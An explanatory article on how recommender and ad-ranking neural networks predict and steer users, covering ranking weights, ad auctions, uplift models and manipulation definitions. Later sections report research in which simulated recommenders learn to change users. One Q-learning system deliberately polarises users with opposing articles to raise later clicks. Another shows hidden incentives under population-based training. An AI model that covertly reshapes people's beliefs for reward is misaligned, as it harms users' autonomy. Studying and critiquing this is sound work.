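# Neural networks that predict and manipulate user behaviour, and the business incentives behind the research

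## What does it mean to say that a neural network manipulates its users?

Many online services use neural networks, computer models that learn patterns from data, to predict what each user will do next and to choose what that user sees. Streaming services use them to recommend films, social networks to order posts, and advertising systems to pick ads. Chatbots also run on neural networks, but choose words rather than items. The companies behind these services are platforms, which select content, products or answers for people and earn money from what those people do next, such as renewing a subscription, watching an advertisement or buying something.

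Critics who say that a neural network manipulates its users are usually making three claims: that a firm can predict behaviour, that it can change behaviour, and that changing it wrongs the user. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A firm might forecast purchases very well but have little power to alter them, and it might change what people do in ways they welcome.

### The loop

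Netflix is a simple first case because the company describes its system in plain language. It records what each member watches, for how long, at what time of day and on which device, and how the member rates titles. It combines these records with those of members who have similar tastes, and with facts about the titles such as genre and actors, to estimate how likely the member is to enjoy each title. Netflix uses these estimates to arrange the home page, with the strongest recommendations at the top and, in most languages, on the left of each row. The member then picks something or leaves, the system records the result as new data, and the cycle of observing, predicting and selecting starts again.

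A neural network can do the predicting. It consists of layers of simple units, and the connections between units have numerical strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights using examples, known as training data. One example might record that a member saw a thriller on the home page on a Friday evening and watched it. If the network had put the chance of the member watching it at 20%, the training program would compare that forecast with the outcome and shift the weights slightly so that the network gave a higher figure. After a very large number of such corrections, the forecasts become useful for new evenings and new films. The result is a behaviour model, a network that turns records of past actions into the probability of a person's next one.

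The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. People choose it, and it may not match what they care about. Netflix's own description shows a small mismatch. The company introduces its estimates as the likelihood that a member will *enjoy* a title, but later says it updates its algorithms to better predict what the member is most likely to *watch*. Platforms often rely on engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time or comments, because they can record it for everyone.

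A behaviour model only forecasts, whereas reinforcement learning trains a system to act. The system tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many trials shifts towards the actions that bring the most total reward. In a video feed, the actions would be choices of video, and the reward might be minutes watched. The user takes the place of the board and opponent in a computer's chess training. If the system counts rewards over many later steps (long-horizon optimisation), it can choose a video that brings slightly less viewing now but leads to more next week.

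### Chollet's argument and the first replies

In March 2018 Facebook was being criticised because Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had helped Donald Trump's election campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. Much of the criticism concerned privacy. François Chollet, a Google engineer and the main author of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, thought there was a worse problem. In a Twitter thread, *Please show some conscience* (Chollet 2018), he pointed out that Facebook could measure what its users did and also controlled the information they received. He wrote that anyone with both perception and action has an AI problem in the technical sense. One can observe people's current state, adjust what they see, and repeat until the desired opinions or behaviours appear. He called this an "RL loop", after reinforcement learning.

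Chollet also argued in the thread that a good part of AI research, especially the part in which Facebook was investing, develops methods for solving such optimisation problems efficiently. If so, a researcher with no interest in influencing anyone may still be improving the methods used to do it. Chollet asked people who work in AI not to help Facebook or take part in its "research ecosystem".

Chollet argued that mass control had not already happened because the technology was still poor. By his account, ad targeting across the industry ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, until 2015, and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) began to reach feeds and ad networks only around 2016. His explanation no longer applies. The code that X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published for its "For You" feed relies mainly on a transformer, the type of neural network behind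 today's chatbots, to judge which posts suit a user. But better prediction does not by itself show that a feed can change people's opinions, and the thread offered little evidence of that beyond a reference to Facebook's past experiments on its users.

Chollet's essay *What worries me about AI* describes ways a feed could manipulate users without showing them a false statement. It could show posts that express an unwelcome view mainly to people who will attack them, and posts that express a welcome view mainly to people who will like them. It could also give prominence to a user's friends who hold a certain opinion, so that the opinion looks more common than it is.

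The essay and the thread both describe a controller with a particular opinion in mind. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet said that the algorithms had no explicit political goal and mostly maximised engagement, but that outrageous or invented stories can do well under that goal without anybody intending it. This accusation is different and more plausible, because it doesn't require a propagandist inside the company, only an objective that someone chose for ordinary commercial reasons.

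Journalists answered the thread within a day or so. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* objected mainly that minds are hard to change. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan cited an estimate that seeing one additional advertisement shifts the partisan vote of about two people in 10,000. The article also noted that Americans get news from many sources, and that political polarisation had grown fastest among the elderly, who use the internet least. Party loyalty is part of people's identity, unlike their choice of soap, so a system that can sell things may still fail to turn conservatives into liberals.

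This is a good reply to talk of "mass population control", but only a partial reply to the concern about the loop. One extra advertisement is a poor model of a feed that adapts to the same person for years. A platform can also make money without changing anyone's vote. It only needs another half hour of viewing or a purchase, which are easier to get. Still, the burden was on Chollet to show that long exposure adds up to a large effect, and he had not done so.

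Others objected to Chollet singling out Facebook. According to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), the journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but added that Google also exploited AI with little public oversight. Chollet called this "the laziest kind of thinking". VentureBeat likewise told its readers to consider the source, as both companies serve content by algorithm. Chollet argued in his essay that a product is dangerous when it both senses users' states and selects what they see, takes up hours of their day, and has a social side, and when its owner profits from manipulating them and keeping them there. Web search mostly doesn't meet these conditions, and dissatisfied users can easily switch to a competitor. But Google also owns YouTube, which meets most of them. The distinction holds better between kinds of product than between companies. Chollet himself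 later used YouTube as an example of a service whose users should be able to set the algorithm's goal.

### From prediction to manipulation

The same X feed shows where prediction stops and choice begins. For each candidate post the network estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author. X then computes a ranking score, in essence a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

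Actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. In an invented example, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a reply counts the same as a like, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. If a reply counts ten times as much, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B ranks first. Changing the weight changes which behaviour the feed favours, even though the forecasts about the user stay the same.

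Putting B on top to get more replies is steering, which means influencing a person towards an outcome that someone else has chosen. Steering can be open, as when a shop assistant recommends a coat. Manipulation is the objectionable kind of steering, and definitions of it differ. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, for some goal, without their full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires that the steering be covert and its objective hidden from the user. Read strictly, either definition might cover many ordinary feeds, because few people know what their feed maximises.

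Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower idea of manipulation: influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This shifts attention from secrecy to method, which has some merit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two together too closely. Autoplay is a plausible example of the problem, since a viewer may know exactly why the next episode starts by itself and still stay up until two in the morning watching.

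In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on and ask how one could detect each, without trying to settle the definition.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise the reward, or lower the error, that it receives in training. One can check by drawing the causal links from the system's choices to its reward. If a path runs through the user's beliefs, preferences or mood, the incentive is there. The system may still never act on it, for lack of data or training.
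- **Intent.** This has nothing to do with consciousness. A system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. The point is to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke. Researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and responsibility stays with the designers in any case.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Those who know and agree are being persuaded, on this account, and those who know and do not agree are being coerced. It remains unclear what exactly they must know: that an algorithm is at work, how it chooses, or how the company trained it.
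- **Harm.** The usual test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence. But without it compared with what? The alternative to a feed might be posts in order of time, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all, and the answer can change with the comparison.

Some philosophers hold that bypassing a person's judgement is wrong even when the result is good, because it damages that person's autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly count harm in the process separately from harm in the outcome.

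### Three cases

**A film recommendation.** The incentive on the Netflix home page is weak, though perhaps not zero, because Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender can gain from making its users more predictable. A system that only ranks tonight's titles by tonight's probabilities does not plan around the member's future tastes, so it lacks intent in the relevant sense. The influence is also fairly open, since the page presents its rows as recommendations and members can search the whole catalogue. The likely harm is minor, such as an evening spent on a dull film. This is mild steering, and calling it manipulation would make the word meaningless. The verdict would change if a service promoted a film because it was cheap to license while presenting it as a match for the member's taste, even though the screen would look the same.

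A feed tuned for watch time has a clear incentive to change its viewers, because any change that keeps them watching longer raises its score, even one they would not want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of nudging people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. Whether the system has intent depends largely on how far ahead it optimises. A model that estimates viewing time for the next video alone has little to plan, while one that maximises viewing over months could in principle cultivate a habit. The influence is partly covert because users see every video but usually not the goal behind the selection.

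Harm is the hardest of the four to judge in this case. YouTube explained in 2021 that it had added watch time to its signals in 2012 because ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles, and that views immediately fell by 20%. It later found watch time insufficient too, since people regret some of what they watch. It now asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings of everyone who does not answer. The company also reported that demoting salacious and tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, so the objective and the viewer's interest do not always conflict. But these are the company's own figures, and a high rating just after a video is weak evidence that the viewer wanted to spend the whole evening on the site. Carroll and colleagues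 suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, but note that some answers would run against the platform's interests.

Suppose a retailer instructs its shopping assistant to sell a certain vacuum cleaner and not to mention the instruction. The incentive axis fits awkwardly, because Carroll and colleagues define it by rewards in training, but this goal comes from a written instruction given after training, and the retailer gets the profit. Intent is much easier to establish than in a feed, because the objective is written down and one can check whether the replies change to serve it. Covertness depends on whether the customer knows that the assistant is promoting this model. Without a clear notice, the customer may mistake a sales pitch for neutral advice. If the vacuum cleaner is a good buy, the outcome does no harm, but a customer who wasn't told has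 still lost the chance to discount the advice.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie would not fully solve this. Carroll and colleagues observe that a person who wants to keep someone off a plane can talk about real crashes that happened recently. The shopping assistant could similarly cite a rival product's worst reviews.

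## How do platforms predict what a user will do next?

To predict what a user will do next, a platform starts with a log of what they have done. It adds a record when the user watches a video to the end, scrolls past a post or buys something through an ad. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these records at Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Each record holds the time, the type of action, an identifier for the item and the part of the service where the action happened, and some also include a numerical summary of the content. The advertising models in the paper's experiments used up to 5,000 past actions per user. Platforms also use ads that a user saw and ignored as examples of someone not clicking, and these far outnumber the examples of clicks.

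The platform has to fill a screen in a fraction of a second, choosing from perhaps millions of items. Running a large neural network on every item would take too long, so most big systems work in two stages. A quick, rough method picks out hundreds or thousands of candidates (retrieval), and a slower, more accurate model scores them (ranking).

### Embeddings and retrieval

Neural networks do arithmetic on their inputs, which doesn't work for identifiers because video 4,000 isn't twice as much of anything as video 2,000. The usual solution is an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a user, an item or a category. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes embeddings as the rows of a large table. The system uses an identifier to find the matching row and feeds its numbers into the network. Training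 adjusts the rows along with the network's weights. Items that draw similar reactions from the same people tend to end up with similar rows, though nobody decides what a particular number means.

To compare a user with an item, a system can multiply their two lists number by number and add up the results, a calculation called the dot product. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a keen runner has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), a video about marathon training has (0.8, 0.0) and a video about baking bread has (0.1, 0.9). The marathon video scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.72, and the bread video scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, few of which correspond to anything as simple as "likes sport".

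The platform can then retrieve candidates by searching for the items whose embeddings best match the user's, and fast methods can do this without checking every item. Platforms usually combine several sources of candidates. xAI's *x algorithm*, the published description of the "For You" feed on X, lists two main sources of posts: accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model that searches posts from everyone else. An item that no source retrieves cannot appear, however well the ranking model would have scored it.

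Engineers can test this stage on past behaviour by measuring how often the 100 best candidates include the item the user went on to engage with. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that an established Meta system did this 29.0% of the time and the paper's new system 36.9%. A version of the new system that used only the content of items reached 11.6%, so knowing what a video is about helps much less than knowing who watched it and what else those people did.

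### Scoring the candidates

The ranking model evaluates each candidate in more detail. It uses information about the user, the item, any earlier interactions between them, and circumstances such as the time of day and the device. It then estimates a separate probability for each of several actions, such as a click or a purchase.

The design that Naumov and colleagues published shows how this can work. The model computes the dot product of every pair of embeddings, so that it can pick up combinations, such as a certain kind of user with a certain kind of advertiser. It passes the results through further layers, which produce a single number z. A final formula, the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

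p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is −3.5, for instance, p is about 0.03, a 3% chance of a click.

To train a click predictor, engineers need a measure of how wrong each forecast was. The standard one is the log-loss:

loss = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability of a click, and y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Only one of the two terms counts for each example. If the user clicked, a forecast of 3% gives a loss of 3.51 and a forecast of 30% gives a loss of 1.20. If the user did not click, the same forecasts give losses of 0.03 and 0.36. Training adjusts the weights and embeddings to lower the average loss over billions of examples.

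This loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability for a group of similar users matches the share who click. If 3 out of 100 similar users click, a model that gives each of them a 3% chance has an average loss of about 0.13, while one that gives each of them a 30% chance has an average loss of about 0.38. Platforms can therefore treat the output as a probability and use it in calculations.

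The loss also gives a rough idea of how predictable people are. Meta's researchers divide it by the loss of a crude model that gives everyone the same average chance. The result, which they call normalized entropy, is 1 for a model no better than the crude one and 0 for perfect prediction. Zhai and colleagues' best ranking model scored 0.48 on the platform's main engagement action and 0.76 on its main measure of consumption. Much of what a user does with any single item remains unpredictable, even for one of the largest models of its time. Uncertain predictions are still useful to a platform because it makes billions of them a day, and small improvements in accuracy add up.

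### From probabilities to an order

A feed has to turn several probabilities into one order. The usual method is a ranking score like X's, the sum of each predicted probability times its weight. Suppose the candidates include a holiday photo and a complaint about parking. The model gives the photo a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. It gives the complaint 0.04 and 0.05. If the firm sets the weight of a like at 1 and that of a comment at 15, the scores are:

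- Photo: 1 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25
- Complaint: 1 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.79

The complaint ranks well above the photo. With equal weights, the photo would have ranked first, scoring 0.11 to the complaint's 0.09. The complaint moves ahead once a comment counts for more than one and a half likes. A more accurate model wouldn't settle which post belongs on top, because data about users can't establish how many likes a comment is worth.

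Real weights can be just as lopsided. Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, points to documentation in which a reply counted for far more than a like. It also notes that the release left out key parameters and the data, so outsiders could read the formula but couldn't use it to reproduce the feed.

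Firms often settle such questions by A/B testing, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a service and comparing the results. A test can show that putting more weight on comments brings more comments or more return visits, but people still have to decide which of those results counts as success.

Platforms usually adjust the score before using it to choose posts. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found two adjustments after the weighted sum in X's more recent code. One reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, so that a single prolific account can't fill the screen. The other multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a factor such as 0.7. If the parking complaint came from an account the user doesn't follow, this would cut its score from 0.79 to 0.55, which is still higher than the photo's.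 The system then selects the posts with the highest scores and applies some final filters. Descriptions of a particular feed quickly become outdated, however. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several models that work together, all of which change frequently.

### The ad auction

Each time an ad space comes up, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Instagram says it bases an ad's "total value score" mainly on the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. The estimated action rate is the ranking model's forecast of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants. The ad with the highest score gets the space.

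The bid and the forecast work together. Meta's *Bidding overview*, written for software developers, explains that the company combines the bid with the probability of the desired action to get an "effective bid". In a simple version, with two ads of equal quality and a bid for each purchase, one can just multiply:

| Ad | Bid per purchase | Predicted chance of purchase | Expected value of one showing |
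|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $20 | 0.5% | $0.10 |
| Running socks | $5 | 3% | $0.15 |

The sock ad wins, although the sock maker bid a quarter as much, because over 1,000 showings the platform would expect 30 purchases of socks, worth $150 in bids, or five purchases of shoes, worth $100. An advertiser with a modest budget can therefore beat a rich one by appealing to people who are likely to buy.

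Errors matter more in the ad auction than in a feed that ranks by a single forecast. A feed that overestimated every probability by half would still rank items in the same order. The auction, however, multiplies each forecast by a sum of money. If the true chance of selling the shoes is 0.8%, one showing is worth $0.16 and the wrong ad has won. Xiong and colleagues describe the probabilities in Meta's system as calibrated, meaning that a forecast of 3% should come true about 3% of the time. They note that the company uses these probabilities to set prices in the auction as well as to rank ads.

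### From YouTube's recommender to sequences of actions

YouTube was an early large example of the two-stage design with neural networks in both stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one network that generates candidates and another that ranks them, and reports dramatic improvements from the change to deep learning. The first network cut millions of videos to a few hundred, according to del Río's lecture slides, *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations* (2016). It treated recommendation as a multiple-choice question about which of those millions of videos the user would watch now. The models had about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on hundreds of billions of examples, according to a passage that Downes quotes in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*.

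YouTube's ranking goal was more commercial than the word "recommendation" suggests. According to *Video Recommednation*, npatta01's notes on the paper, YouTube's engineers kept adjusting the goal in response to A/B tests, but it was generally a simple function of the watch time they expected from showing a video. A long video with a modest chance of a click could therefore rank above a short one that almost everybody would open.

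Platforms normally use such forecasts inside their own systems, but Facebook also seems to have tried selling them more directly. In April 2018, The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* reported on a leaked document that described a service called "loyalty prediction". Facebook offered to search its more than two billion users for people "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, so that the brand could advertise to them before they left. Facebook could draw on data such as location, details of Wi-Fi networks, video viewing and how similar users were to their friends.

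Facebook replied that it had already been open about using machine learning for ads. It called it a "mischaracterization" to say that it used FBLearner Flow, the internal software at the centre of the story, for marketing. The document also referred to gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that combines many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, so the product may not have used a neural network. A sales pitch is also weak evidence that the product worked, and The Intercept reported no figures on how often the forecasts came true or how many customers the ads retained.

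Frank Pasquale, a law professor interviewed by The Intercept, feared that such predictions could become self-fulfilling, because a firm that has made a prediction has a financial interest in making it true. In this case the interest would probably be the opposite, since the brand pays to prevent the predicted outcome. Either way, the forecast gives someone a reason to intervene, unlike a mere guess about what a person would like to watch.

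In July 2019 Facebook (2019) released the code for DLRM, a model designed by Naumov and colleagues, partly because researchers outside the big companies had few realistic models to study. Models like DLRM handled much of the industry's recommendation work for years. They relied heavily on features that engineers had built by hand, such as a user's past rate of clicking on posts about a topic. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the quality of these older models stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters.

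Zhai and colleagues' alternative, HSTU, borrows from language models. A language model reads a sequence of words and predicts the next one. HSTU reads a sequence of items and responses, for example:

marathon video, watched to the end; bread video, skipped; shoe review, liked; new running video, ?

The model predicts the missing entry in the sequence, marked with a question mark. In retrieval, that entry is the next item the user will respond to well. This approach makes most handmade features unnecessary, because the model can infer from the sequence, for example, how often the user clicks on running videos.

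Unlike a language model, which has a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 pieces of words, a large platform has billions of items and adds more every minute. Much of the paper is therefore about reducing the computation required. The resulting models had up to 1.5 trillion parameters. In online A/B tests, the new ranking model raised the platform's main engagement measure by 12.4% and its main consumption measure by 4.4%, compared with a system that hundreds of people had refined over several years. Quality also kept rising predictably with the amount of computation, as it does in language models.

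Zhai and colleagues suggest that models of this kind could reduce clickbait, because a system that processes long histories can link a choice made today to how the user fares later. That is possible, but the published tests measured engagement and consumption, and a platform could use the same ability to link today's choice to next month's viewing time.

### Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model

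Meta now applies this approach to advertising on a very large scale. In November 2025, it described its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) as the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation. A foundation model is a large general model that a company trains once and then adapts to many tasks. GEM helps predict how users will respond to ads, while other tools write the ads, despite the word "generative" in GEM's name.

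GEM uses data on how people interact with ads and ordinary posts. Some of this data is a sequence, such as a user's history of views and clicks. The rest consists of attributes, such as the user's age and location or the format of the ad. Some earlier designs lost detail because they compressed the whole history into a short summary before combining it with anything else. GEM keeps the full sequence and alternates between layers that process the history and layers that combine it with the attributes. It also learns across Meta's services, so a user's reactions to video ads on Instagram can improve predictions for their Facebook feed.

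A model of this size is too slow to run each time someone scrolls. Meta instead uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that make the everyday predictions. It does this mainly through knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's forecasts as well as from real outcomes. Suppose a user ignored an ad for running socks. The log records only that there was no click. If GEM had put the chance of a click at 8%, the small model also learns that a click was a real possibility, so it gets more information from the same example. The forecasts can become outdated, so Meta adds a component that corrects them with the latest outcomes before the small model uses them. The smaller models can also reuse parts of GEM directly. Meta reports that its methods transfer knowledge twice as effectively as standard distillation.

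By August 2026 GEM had grown to trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network, according to a Meta post about training. YouTube's models had about one billion ten years earlier. GEM trains on several thousand of the latest graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train chatbots. Over 12 months Meta quadrupled the computation used for training and made its use of the chips twice as efficient.

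In a second post from that month, Meta explains how it now splits the processing of users' histories between two models. A large model processes thousands of a user's past actions in the background, without reference to any particular ad, and stores the result as an embedding. When an ad space becomes available, a small, fast model combines this embedding with the user's latest actions and the ads on offer. In the version that Xiong and colleagues tested, the embedding was a list of 2,048 numbers, which the system updated mainly after a purchase or another conversion. The large model used more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the small one, and about half of any improvement in the large model carried over to the final ranking.

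For a given amount of computation, longer histories improved the forecasts more than deeper or wider networks did. When histories were limited to 1,000 actions, the best mix was half ad views and half conversions. Conversions alone did worse because most people buy so rarely that the list included old purchases that no longer reflected what they wanted. Ad views alone did worst.

### What a conversion gain measures

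Meta reported that GEM's launch raised ad conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. In August 2026 it reported cumulative conversion gains of 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, where ad clicks had also risen by 3.5%, and credited them to the new sequence models and its broader improvements. These figures may partly count the same gains as the earlier ones, so the two sets can't be added together. Xiong and colleagues report more specifically that, across several large A/B tests, their two-part design improved normalized entropy by only about 0.25% but raised conversions on Facebook Feed and Reels by 4.3%. Evidently, a tiny improvement in prediction can change which ads win often enough to matter to the business.

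These gains are relative. If 1,000 of every 100,000 showings of an ad had led to a purchase before, a 5% gain would bring that to 1,050. Presumably, 50 more people bought something because the ads suited them better. Some were probably glad to find the product. Others may have bought something they would otherwise have bought from another advertiser, or something they later regretted.

Some people who buy a product after seeing an ad for it may have been about to buy it anyway. A model that predicts purchases well will find people who are already close to buying. If a platform counts every purchase that follows an ad, showing the ad to those people raises the count even when the ad doesn't affect what they buy. A/B tests that compare one way of choosing ads with another don't remove this problem. Removing it would require a comparison with similar people who saw no ad.

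Meta says the ads that GEM selects are better aligned with people's preferences, but the user results it reports are conversions and clicks. It reports no return rates or buyer ratings. YouTube found that watch time alone was a poor guide to what viewers thought of a video, so it had to ask them, and there is no obvious reason why purchases should be a better guide. Asking a sample of buyers a month later whether they would buy the same thing again would be a first step toward measuring whether the ads match their preferences.

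## When does a system built to predict begin to steer?

Some people who buy after seeing an ad would have bought anyway, which matters when a platform has to decide who sees the ad. Suppose a shop can pay to reach one of two customers:

| | Chance of buying with the ad | Chance of buying without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Customer 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

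A behaviour model that predicts purchases picks customer 1, who is five times as likely to buy as customer 2, even though the ad makes almost no difference to customer 1. If the shop showed the ad to 1,000 people like customer 1, 300 would buy, but 290 of them would have bought without it. Among 1,000 people like customer 2, only 60 would buy, but 40 of them would do so because of the ad. The difference in the last column is the uplift, and a model that estimates uplift picks customer 2.

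A firm that targets by uplift is steering people deliberately, because it spends its money where it expects to change what they do. The steering may be as mild as sending a discount voucher.

### Training an uplift model

Nobody can observe the same customer both seeing and not seeing an ad at the same moment. *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (2017) explains that even the training data therefore doesn't contain the right answers. A log can record that a customer saw the ad and bought the product, but not what the customer would have done without seeing it.

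Uplift models get around this with a randomised experiment. The company randomly chooses which customers see the ad. If similar customers buy more often in the group that saw it, the ad is the likely reason. The simplest method trains one behaviour model on each group. For a new customer, it subtracts the forecast without the ad from the forecast with it, which for customer 2 would ideally give 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04.

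But uplift is often smaller than the errors in either forecast. If the first model put customer 1's chance of buying at 0.32 instead of 0.30, the estimated uplift would be 0.03, three times the true figure. Other methods therefore estimate the difference directly. One kind divides customers into groups in the way that best separates people who respond strongly to the ad from people who don't. Some methods also look for customers whom the ad makes less likely to buy.

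Experiments of this kind cost money because, as *Affordable Uplift* (2019) points out, the company has to advertise to people it would normally ignore and leave out people it would normally target. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the existing targeting model, so the company can mostly follow its usual scores and still collect a usable comparison. It also notes that companies commonly use A/B tests to measure a campaign's overall benefit, but rarely to find out which customers it affected.

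According to *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020), uplift models have chosen customers more effectively than random targeting or ordinary prediction. In one experiment, a company approached 8,249 customers whose policies were due for renewal and left another 3,719 alone. Every uplift method tested did better at retaining customers than random targeting.

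### A reason to change the user

Uplift models usually estimate how one ad affects one purchase. A feed repeatedly selects content for the same person, and what it shows today may affect how that person responds next month.

Suppose a feed can show two kinds of item. A user clicks on a broad item with probability 0.3 and on a provocative item with probability 0.2. But each time the feed shows a provocative item, there is a 10% chance that it permanently changes the user, who then clicks on provocative items with probability 0.5.

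A system that counts only the next click would always show the broad item. Long-horizon optimisation also counts later clicks, but usually gives them less weight. The discount factor, γ, sets how much less: a click one step later is worth γ times as much as a click now, a click two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The total value of always showing broad items is

0.3 / (1 − γ)

For provocative items, let V be the total value with a user who hasn't changed yet and W the total value with one who has:

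W = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

V = 0.2 + γ(0.9V + 0.1W)

The second equation adds the immediate chance of a click to the discounted value of the next step, when the user is still the same with probability 0.9 and has changed with probability 0.1. Solving it for different discount factors gives:

| Discount factor | Broad items | Provocative items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.83 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

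The provocative item becomes the better choice once the discount factor passes about 0.83. Changing a user takes ten showings on average, and until then the system loses a tenth of a click with each showing. At a discount factor of 0.5, a click ten steps away is worth only a thousandth of a click now, so the later gain in clicks never makes up for the early loss. At 0.9, it is worth about a third of a click now.

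The code specifies only clicks and a discount factor, and no term in the reward refers to changing users. The system doesn't need a concept of a changed user either, as long as heavy clicking tends to follow runs of provocative items in its data. The 10% is essential, however, because if the items never changed anyone, the broad item would be the better choice at every discount factor.

The arithmetic would also be the same if the second item were a chess lesson, which bores most people until they learn the game, so a system with an incentive to change users does not always have an incentive to harm them.

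### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting the discount factor to zero, so that the system counts only the immediate reward, doesn't always prevent steering. The paper starts with a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also by changing them or driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. A technical detail of the training may be all that hides it, and engineers may change that detail for an unrelated reason.

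One test of this is a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. With a discount factor of zero, which means that only the current step's points count, the program should always defect, and under a basic training method it almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Many programs now learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated a step earlier scored better at selection, so they survived. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

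Another variation used Q-learning instead of selection. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came right after an earlier round of cooperation. As a result, it credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

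Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a small neural network chose the articles. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. This extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate, so less accurate networks apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

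The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a program's changes goes to another program. This worked well in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

Perhaps few platforms train their feeds in exactly this way, but A/B testing is also a kind of selection. If a company tries several versions of a feed for three weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement, a version that changes its users in ways that raise engagement within that time has an advantage. This could happen even if every model in the feed predicts only the next click.

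### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans object that Krueger and colleagues' methods don't reflect current practice in recommendation, and study systems designed to plan ahead.

"User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems" begins with a diagram of causes. On one path, which the designers intend, a recommendation leads to a click and then to a reward. On the other, a recommendation changes the user's opinions, which affect later clicks and rewards. If the system can gain reward along this second path, it can learn to exploit it, which the paper calls user tampering. A system has learned user tampering if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

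Their simulated recommender offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. They simplified this rule from research which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more partisan. They trained a Q-learning system on five such users, from strong left to strong right.

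With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not become more partisan under the simulation's rules, and the system showed them what they liked. The same three phases appeared with users who had not been part of its training.

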